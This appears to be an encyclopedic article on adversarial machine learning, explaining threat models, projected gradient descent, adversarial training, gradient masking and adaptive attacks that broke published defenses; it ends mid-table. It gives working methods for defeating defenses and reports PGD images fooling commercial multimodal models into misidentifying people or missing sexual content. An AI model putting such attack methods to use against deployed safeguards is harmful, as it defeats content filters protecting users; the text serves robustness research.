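# Adaptive attacks as a peer-review standard for defenses in adversarial machine learning

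## Adversarial examples, defenses and threat models

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can make machine-learning models fail and how to build models that resist them. Much of it concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. In the usual case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but an image classifier that recognized the animal in the original now names another one. A defense is a change to a model or system meant to make such attacks fail. Researchers usually report its strength as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

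Many of the reported figures have not held up when researchers seriously tried to disprove them. One defense, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a neural network and sets the rest to zero. The paper proposing it reported a robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, and was accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked the defense under the same conditions and reduced that figure to 0.16%. It was one of thirteen accepted defenses they chose to study, and their attacks got past all of them.

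Security conferences have also accepted defenses that turned out not to work. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted Sabre, a defense whose paper reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) fixed a bug in Sabre's evaluation code by changing one line and measured a robust accuracy of 0%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that variants of known, simple attacks regularly break defenses from top conferences.

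Researchers concluded that a robustness claim should be believed only after someone has tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or modified to defeat that particular defense, and reviewers came to expect authors to try such attacks. The evidence is more mixed on how firmly reviewers hold to this expectation, whether it has reached defenses for language models, and whether AI agents can now carry out the attacks.

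### Threat models

A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the attacker. A threat model does this by stating assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one nobody can design an experiment that would prove a claim of robustness false.

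An attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong answer or, in a targeted attack, a specific one. A malware writer, for example, wants a classifier to label malicious programs as harmless and has no interest in the opposite mistake.

Most work assumes that the attacker has either white-box or black-box access. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and the defense, including the weights. A black-box attacker can only query the model, and learns more from a system that returns a probability for every class than from one that returns only the top label.

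Researchers limit the attacker's capabilities with a budget, because an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck, and no classifier should still label it a frog. The most common budget for images uses the max norm (ℓ∞), which caps how far any single value in the image may move. For example, a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which makes 3,072 values in all. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by up to 8 steps in either direction, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Even if the attacker changes all 3,072 values, the picture still looks like the same frog.

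People were puzzled at first that such small changes could do so much harm. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples", reported that an imperceptible change to an image could arbitrarily change a network's prediction, and that the same altered image often fooled other networks too. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, starting with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the products. If an attacker shifts every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum moves by εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. For the frog, 3,072 times 8/255 is about 96, so the sum moves as much as it would if the attacker changed 96 values of average weight across their whole range.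 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

The threat model constrains attackers as well as defenders. An attack breaks a defense if it shows, within the defense's own threat model, that the robustness claim is false. If a paper claims robustness only to input changes below a certain size, researchers can still learn something useful by fooling the model with a different sort of change, but Carlini and colleagues would not call that a break.

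Critics fairly object that pixel budgets describe few real attackers. Someone who wants to get a banned image past a filter can alter it heavily or make a new one. Carlini, who helped create one of the best-known attacks, concedes the point in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”* (2022) and wishes the original paper had made it. The argument for keeping pixel budgets is that they make claims exact enough to test, and that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. But a model that withstands tiny changes may still fail against larger ones, so a high score under a pixel budget is weak evidence that the model is safe in use.

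### Worst-case robustness

Once the budget is fixed, robustness has an exact definition. Carlini and colleagues define it as a worst-case loss, written here as R:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{z:\,d(x,z)<\varepsilon} L(f(z),y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its true label and f the model. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse, d measures the distance between the original and an altered image z, and ε is the budget. The maximum is the loss on the most damaging image within the budget, and 𝔼 averages it over all the images the model might be given. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of images for which a perfect attacker could make the model answer wrongly, and the remaining share is the true robust accuracy.

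Nobody can compute that maximum for a network of useful size. Even if the attacker changes values only in whole steps, each of the frog image's 3,072 values has up to 17 possible settings, so the number of candidate images has about 3,780 digits. Random sampling works well for measuring ordinary accuracy but is nearly useless here. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

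Researchers estimate a defense's robustness by running an attack that searches for adversarial versions of test images and counting how often it succeeds. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed one may have missed an adversarial version that exists. Any attack therefore gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial version exists within the perturbation budget. Such proofs exist for some networks, but in 2019 they could guarantee far less robustness than attacks suggested for the best unproven defenses, and each proof covered only the particular images checked.

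### Gradient descent on the input

The searches that work best use gradients, as training does. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method, which does this in one step by shifting every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss.

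One jump is crude, because the best direction changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, takes many small steps instead:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
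3. Move each value a small fixed step up or down, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip any value that has left the budget back to the edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step, then give the final image to the model.

In symbols, one round is

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i,y))\big)$$

where α is the step size. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel value of 120 might start at 117 and climb to 127 in five steps; the sixth would take it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128.

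PGD is simpler than Carlini's earlier attack, which ran 10,000 iterations with twenty rounds of tuning on top. Carlini now thinks the simpler method deserved to prevail. Simplicity matters because anyone who attacks a new defense has to adjust the attack and work out why it fails.

A model's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 8. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Stopping at the one-step attack would have overstated the model's robustness by at least ten points, because even the 45.8% is only an upper bound.

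Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that PGD gives a tight upper bound on robust accuracy. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. But they had studied ordinary networks and networks trained to resist PGD. Other defenses can show gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks get no useful direction although adversarial inputs still exist, so a failed PGD attack is very weak evidence that they are robust. An attack can also fail because it has the wrong objective. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examined a defense that adds decoy classes to catch altered images and then maps each decoy back to the correct class. Its robust accuracy was 58.61%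 under a widely used suite of attacks, but 29.52% under an attack that avoided the decoys as well as the true class.

Plain PGD also remains a practical threat to systems whose internals the attacker cannot see. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran it on publicly available image models and gave the resulting images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify people or overlook sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

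### Adversarial training

The same search can strengthen a model. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network while it is still learning and has it learn from the results. For each batch of training images the computer runs an attack, replaces the images with their adversarial versions, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights. Mądry and colleagues describe this as one problem nested inside another:

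$$\min_{\theta} R(f_\theta)=\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{z:\,d(x,z)<\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(z),y)\Big]$$

R is the worst-case loss defined earlier, and the subscript indicates that the model is a network with weights θ. The attacker chooses the altered image z within the budget that maximizes the loss, and the developer chooses the weights that minimize this worst-case loss.

The quality of the attack used in training determines what the network learns. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean images and one-step adversarial examples of handwritten digits, and the error rate on such adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, the test used the same weak attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained on the one-step attack had no robustness to PGD. Training on PGD itself produced the model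 with 45.8% accuracy.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by about eight points, from the 95.2% that a network of this type reached with ordinary training. It also required more computation, because seven steps of PGD add seven gradient computations before every update. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness "still far from satisfactory". Nine years later, Yu and colleagues still count adversarial training among the most effective approaches, which suggests that few alternatives have done better. Partly because of the loss in clean accuracy, authors now normally report clean and robust accuracy side by side, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes.

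### Secret keys and secret methods

Attacks that use the model's own gradients assume white-box access. Security researchers justify this assumption, even if real attackers rarely have such access, with Kerckhoffs' principle. The principle comes from an 1883 work on cryptography and holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Designers may keep a key secret, but they should not rely on keeping the method secret, because methods leak and a published defense is already described in its paper.

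Carlini and colleagues hold that a defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for every input qualify, provided the attacker knows how it draws them. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A practical reason to assume a fully informed attacker is that a defense that withstands one will also withstand an uninformed one, whereas success against an uninformed attacker may last only until that attacker learns more.

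### Where defenses are published

Conferences in computer science fill most of the role that journals have in other fields, and acceptance at a selective conference is the main mark of quality for a new defense. The leading machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The leading security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, CCS (the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security) and NDSS (the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium).

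Reviewers are other researchers, and at these conferences they generally do not know whose paper they are reading. For 2025, NeurIPS scheduled about five weeks for reviewing, then a week for the authors' rebuttal and two weeks for discussion. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a group of papers, then weighs the reviews. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgment "largely determines our program".

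Security conferences differ in their review procedures. For its 2027 meeting, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy allows only acceptance or rejection, and it publishes each accepted paper with a short account of the committee's reasons for accepting it and remaining concerns. USENIX can make acceptance conditional on changes that a reviewer must approve. It also expects authors to submit their code within three days of the paper or explain why they cannot. In both machine learning and security, though, authors choose and run the attacks, and reviewers judge whether those attacks were good enough.

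It has not always been clear which of these venues should publish work on adversarial examples. When Carlini submitted an early attack paper to the European counterpart of the IEEE symposium in 2016, one reviewer replied in one sentence that it was not a security paper and belonged at a machine-learning venue. By 2022 the paper was the sixth most cited ever published at a computer security conference. USENIX now lists the security of machine learning among its topics, but warns that such papers must matter to people who work on the security of computer systems more broadly.

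## Gradient masking: why a failed attack can mislead

A gradient-based attack may fail because the model is robust, or only because gradient masking has left the attack with a gradient that is zero, random or wrong. Nicolas Papernot and five colleagues introduced the term in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients.

A masked model can have a worst-case loss as high as an undefended model's, while the attack stops far short of it because the gradients give no useful direction. Similarly, someone who measures only the slope of the step underfoot can't tell which way a staircase rises, because each step is flat. A robust model has a low worst-case loss, which a better search cannot raise. Papernot and his colleagues argued that hiding the directions in which a model is sensitive gives little protection, because an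 attacker can find them by other means, such as training a substitute model and attacking that.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and warns that a defense may depend on it despite its designers' best efforts to avoid it.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed as a way to make a network less sensitive to small changes. A classifier's last layer gives every class a score, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Distillation adds a temperature T, which divides the logits first:

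$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of class i and p_i is its probability. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The developer trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for seven and 20% for one. The developer then trains a second network of the same size on these probabilities instead of the true labels, again at the high temperature. The developer sets the temperature back to 1 when putting this second network into use.

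Distillation appeared to work very well against an existing attack that makes a model assign an image to a class of the attacker's choice. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%, and on CIFAR-10 from 87.89% to 5.11%. Papernot and colleagues also found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10^30. They reasoned that if small changes to an image barely change the output, an attacker must change the image much more.

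The distilled network's gradients had shrunk largely because of the change in temperature. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. In use, the softmax receives these larger logits without dividing them. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) checked this by adding up the absolute values of the logits for each image. The average total was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

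Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2 logits. The other class then has a probability of about 12%. If all logits grow 100 times, the lead becomes 200 and that probability falls to about e^-200, or roughly 10^-87. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^-45, so the computer stores zero. With the usual training loss, the gradient for each logit is the probability of the class minus its label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. The stored probabilities are now also 1 and 0, so both gradients are zero. Backpropagation works from the output back to the pixels, multiplying these zeros by the derivatives of each earlier layer. The gradient is therefore zero at every pixel, and PGD does not move the image.

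The model in this example is no more robust than before. Multiplying every logit by 100 does not change which one is largest, so the model still misclassifies exactly the same images.

An attacker can restore the gradient by computing the loss from the logits and leaving out the softmax. For an attack aimed at class t, the core of Carlini and Wagner's loss is

$$\ell(x')=\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t$$

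where Z(x')_i is the logit of class i for the altered image x'. The attacker reduces ℓ until it is negative, at which point the model answers t. In the example, ℓ starts at 200, and its gradient is +1 for the correct class's logit and −1 for the target's, however large the logits are. Attacks built on this loss found adversarial examples for every image that Carlini and Wagner tried on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

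They also varied the temperature. The older attack's success rate on MNIST had fallen from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100. With the new attack, the average change needed to fool the network had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had made the older attack fail more often without moving the adversarial examples farther from the original images.

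Even the older attack needed only small repairs. It chose which pixels to change with a heuristic that gave equal weight to every change in the logits, including changes too small to affect any probability. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, a short note that preceded the full paper, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by the temperature, used the gradient of the resulting probabilities and simplified the choice of pixels. These repairs raised the success rate to 96.4%, with 4.7% of the pixels changed on average. They advised researchers whose defense stops an attack to find out why the attack fails. Carlini still thinks the main thing the full paper got right was its argument for gradient descent, because special heuristics are exceptionally hard to adapt to a defended model.

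Distillation also failed against attackers who never used the distilled network's gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, especially when the first network misclassifies them strongly. Carlini and Wagner therefore used an ordinary network to alter images until the wrong class led by a wide margin. At a margin of 40 logits, the images fooled the distilled network essentially every time. A margin of about 20 was enough between two ordinary networks, so distillation had made transfer somewhat harder. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and his colleagues likewise found that the fast gradient sign method failed when they computed it on a distilled network but succeeded when they used a substitute. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), two of distillation's inventors accepted that attackers could evade it and proposed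 a variant.

The arithmetic does not explain everything. The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks when Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature, and they could not explain why.

Very confident networks can have masked gradients even without a defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one mark, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, and the computed gradient was exactly zero. One network kept a robust accuracy of 100% under a strong version of PGD even when the budget let the attacker replace the whole image. Attacking with a loss computed on the logits reduced this to 0%. But at a budget of 8/255, neither attack fooled that network, so a model can have masked gradients and still resist small changes.

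### Obfuscated gradients and their remedies

Some networks learn misleading gradients during training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for the special case of gradient masking that a defense's design makes unavoidable. It distinguishes shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients, and gives a way to overcome each.

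A defense shatters gradients if it contains an operation without a usable derivative, or if numerical errors make the derivative wrong. For example, a defense might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10 before passing the image to the classifier. Values of 118 and 119 both become 120, so the derivative there is zero. But an attacker can still change the classifier's input by raising the value to 126, which rounds to 130.

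The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense forward, rounding included, to get the classifier's actual output. On the backward pass, which computes how the loss depends on each pixel, the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation. If an operation g barely changes the image, the simplest approximation is to pretend that it does nothing, so that its derivative is 1:

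$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Here f is the classifier and x̂ is the current image. The attacker measures the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one. If the loss rises with our pixel's value, four steps of 2 raise the pixel from 118 to 126, within a budget of 8. Because the gradient is approximate, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The forward pass must keep the real operation. When Athalye and colleagues used an approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defense and failed against another.

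Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense. Suppose a defense picks one of two equally likely transformations for each image, and the gradient at some pixel is +3 under one and −1 under the other. The mean is +1, so raising the pixel's value raises the average loss. But an attacker who samples one transformation per step gets the wrong sign half the time. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so its upward and downward steps on that pixel cancel on average.

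Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random draws before each step. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x))=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x))$$

where t is a transformation drawn from the distribution T that the defense uses. In the example, the average of ten draws has the wrong sign only about 5% of the time. EOT was first a tool for attacks in the physical world, where camera angle and lighting vary. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, used it to design a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

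Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense processes each image in a long loop, feeding each round's output into the next. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds, so a hundred factors of 0.5 give about 10^-30 and a hundred factors of 1.5 give about 4 × 10^17. Gradients this small or this large don't help an attacker choose a step.

Reparameterization avoids the loop. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs the loop g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then search over z using gradients of f(h(z)). Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each input with the closest image that an image generator can produce. An attacker can search the generator's images for one that resembles the original and fools the classifier, and a perfect version of the defense would pass that image on unchanged.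 The real Defense-GAN finds the closest image only approximately, and its errors made this attack fail. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead and succeeded 45% of the time.

### Five warning signs

A researcher can often detect masking by comparing attacks whose relative strength is known in advance. Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should raise suspicion:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. Many small steps should do at least as well as a single jump, so the iterative search has probably got stuck.
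- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows, and should do at least as well.
- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails. Without a limit, the attacker can replace the frog with a truck, so robust accuracy should fall to 0%.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images that the gradient-based attack missed. Trying 100,000 random points is a far cruder search and should not win.
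- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every image that a small budget allows is also allowed under a larger one.

One of the ballot classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* clearly shows the last sign, robust accuracy that rises with the attack budget. When the attack used the usual loss, robust accuracy was 16.8% at a budget of 4/255, 30.4% at 8/255 and 64.7% at 16/255. When the attack used a loss on the logits instead, robust accuracy was 0% at all three budgets.

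Athalye and colleagues cautioned that a defense that shows none of these signs may still be masked. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, later built six automatic checks for failed attacks. One flags gradients that are exactly zero. Another samples 100 points very close to an image and raises an alarm if the loss varies by 10% or more on average. They also found an error unrelated to gradients in the four most popular software libraries for these attacks. PGD returned the last image it reached, even if only an earlier one had fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues warn that their checks may also miss some failures, and compare them to software tests, which catch known faults without proving that a program has none.

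### The defenses at ICLR 2018

To find out how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defenses in papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They excluded two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Because they tested every defense that met these criteria, they could not pick only easy targets.

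| Defense | What it does | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy under their attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images that lie unusually far from their neighbors | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
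| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off parts of the network at random | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Randomization | Resizes and pads the image at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward a more probable one | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
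| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples from an earlier model | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six as fully broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. The rows are not a ranking, because the datasets and budgets differ. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is much harder to defend than MNIST. Several of the papers also proposed combining their defense with adversarial training, and for those the table gives results for the defense alone.

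Thermometer encoding, for example, was meant to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It scales each pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, then replaces it with a row of l digits, in which digit k is 1 if the value exceeds k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten digits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and ordinary PGD cannot run.

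The inventors therefore wrote their own attack on the digits. At a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), they measured a robust accuracy of 50% for the encoding alone and 80% when they also used their attack for adversarial training. But the adversarially trained model's accuracy was only 67% on adversarial images made on a different model, without any access to the defended one. This was one of the warning signs, because their white-box attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much.

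To apply BPDA, Athalye and colleagues needed a smooth function close to the encoding. For digit k of a pixel value x they chose

$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1)$$

For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Rounding them up restores the original row. (The published formula rounds down, which is evidently a mistake because it would turn every digit into 0.) The first six numbers rise and fall with the pixel value, so each has a derivative of 1, which the attack can use to find which way to move the pixel value.

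With this change, accuracy with the encoding alone fell from 50% to 0%, and was already 1% at half the perturbation budget. This is no better than an ordinary network. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% of an adversarially trained network without the encoding. The encoding had made the network less robust, because the network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a strong one.

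EOT defeated the randomization defense. The defense's inventors resized each image to a random size and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which gives about 12,500 combinations. Their strongest attack used a small fixed set of these and left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". EOT needs only a fresh sample at each step, and it reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten. The inventors of stochastic activation pruning had tested it with a single step along a single random gradient. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by adding up ten random gradients per step and fixing a division by numbers close to zero. PixelDefend's inventors had claimed 46% accuracy and thought an attack through the full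 defense impractical, because it would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish. BPDA overcame both problems and reduced accuracy to 9%.

Two of the breaks need qualification. The inventors of the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality said they had not meant it as a defense, though they had argued that it was hard to evade. It missed strongly misclassified images made without regard for the detector, so evading it did not require an adaptive attack. One of the input transformations rebuilds an image from patches of clean images, and may work better against an attacker who does not know exactly how it does so.

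The claims of the other two papers held up against the new attacks. Mądry and colleagues had already checked adversarial training for all five warning signs. Cascade adversarial training had claimed much less, with 16% accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget, where the method of Mądry and colleagues exceeds 70%. The 16% figure came from its inventors' own test with a strong attack.

### Masking in newer defenses

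The remedies from 2018 do not work on their own against every later defense. Diffusion purifiers add noise to an image and then use an image-generating model to remove it, ideally along with the attacker's changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares them with simpler filters. Blurring and JPEG compression leave an image nearly unchanged, so BPDA can compute gradients by treating these filters as if they did nothing. But diffusion purifiers alter even clean images substantially, so the same approximation gives poor gradients.

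Exact gradients are hard to compute for these defenses because the purifier runs dozens of steps, and differentiating through them takes a lot of memory. The original evaluation of DiffPure, a leading example, therefore used approximate gradients. *ADBM* (2024) reports that other researchers later judged this evaluation flawed, and that even the improved attacks they proposed were insufficient. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists gradient masking as an unsolved problem and notes that no single procedure covers deterministic, randomized, multimodal and agentic systems.

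For many other defenses, the old methods are enough. *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defense from 2024, combines predictions from several layers of a network, which it runs on noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. When attacks started from a blank image and aimed for "cat", with no limit on how much they could change the image, they produced pictures with catlike features. This was an unusual reason to trust the defense, because it suggested that the gradients were useful.

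In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes. They also tested the original attack by retraining the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial version nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time.

The researchers then attacked the defense in stages. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, had measured a robust accuracy of 61.8%. PGD with 500 steps lowered it to 54.0%. The defense combined its layers' predictions by an elaborate rule that masked the gradient, so the researchers replaced the rule with a plain average, attacked that version and tested the resulting images on the original defense. This lowered robust accuracy to 32.6%. EOT lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more random draws and a different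 loss lowered it to 11.3%.

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report claimed an even more complete break. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's inventors, found a bug in their code that had allowed changes up to ten times the budget. They now recommend saving the final adversarial images to disk and checking them against the original defense with a separate program.

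## What makes an attack adaptive

Carlini et al. and Tramèr et al. call an attack adaptive when it is tailored to the details of one defense in order to disprove that defense's robustness claims. Athalye et al. add that the attacker starts only after the defense is fully specified, uses knowledge of how it works, and is limited only by the threat model. For example, Zhang et al. broke *Ensemble everything everywhere* by revising their attack several times to suit that defense.

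An attack is adaptive if it is designed for the specific defense it targets, whatever access the attacker has. A researcher who runs standard PGD on a defended network has white-box access but may ignore the defense. An attacker with only black-box access can still adapt, because under Kerckhoffs' principle the defense method is public.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. It concerns hostile instructions hidden in material that Google's Gemini model reads, and it recommends "defense-in-the-loop" optimization, in which the attacker improves the attack while the defense is running.

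### Attacks that do not qualify

A strong general-purpose attack is not adaptive, however well it has worked elsewhere. Its inventors chose its loss, step size and number of steps by testing them on earlier models. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attack with the same settings may well fail against a new defense even if that defense is not robust.

Running many such attacks helps less than one might expect. The paper that introduced ensemble diversity, a defense that trains several networks to disagree about the wrong answers, tested it with many attacks. Three of these were PGD and two close variants, one of which differs from PGD only in starting from the original image instead of a random point nearby. If one of the three fails, the others probably will too. Carlini and colleagues prefer fewer attacks that differ in kind, each tuned to the defense.

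An attack that broke one defense may not be adaptive when reused against another. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defense that turns each image into a list of numbers and picks the class whose fixed target list is nearest. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which reminded them of defensive distillation. They tried a technique previously used to break distillation, dividing the logits by a large constant, but accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. They then wrote a loss specific to this defense, measuring the distance from the image's list to the target list of a wrong class. Attacking toward each wrong class in turn with this loss reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

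Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but still isn't robust. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless recommend trying attacks that have beaten similar defenses, because these often work unchanged. Surviving them is only a basic check and doesn't show that a defense is robust.

The weakest test uses an attacker who does not know the defense exists. Mixup inference, for example, blends each image with 15 others and averages the network's logits over the blends. Its inventors reported 63.4% accuracy against an unaware attacker and about 57% against their own adaptive attack, which averaged several finished adversarial images. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in every step of PGD and measured 43.9%. The same network scored 42.5% without the defense, so nearly all of the apparent benefit had come from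 weak attacks. Carlini and Wagner once tested defenses against unaware attackers to show that some failed even then. They later regretted not making that purpose clear and asked others not to cite their paper to justify such tests.

### The thirteen defenses

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether defenses still failed now that most developers were trying adaptive attacks on their own work. They chose defenses that ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS had accepted and that clearly illustrated some idea. If they expected two defenses to fail for the same reason, they kept only one. Because the sample was not random, we cannot estimate from the results what share of all published defenses would fail. But they reported on every defense they selected, not only the ones they broke.

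For each defense, Tramèr et al. (2020) read the paper and then the code, looking for reasons the defense might still be vulnerable. They tested these hypotheses with the simplest attack that might work, usually gradient descent on a new loss, and used each failure to improve the next attempt. They also described their failed attempts, because earlier papers had usually shown only the attack that finally worked.

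The attacks got past all thirteen defenses, although most of the developers had tested theirs adaptively. The developers of twelve defenses confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, except for the Fourier defense (handwritten digits) and temporal dependency (speech). The perturbation budget differs between rows.

| Defense | What it does | Effect of the new attack |
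|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | Accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Flags images whose logits shift under noise | Detection from 71.4% to 0% |
| Generative classifiers | Score how well each class explains the image | Accuracy to 1% or less |
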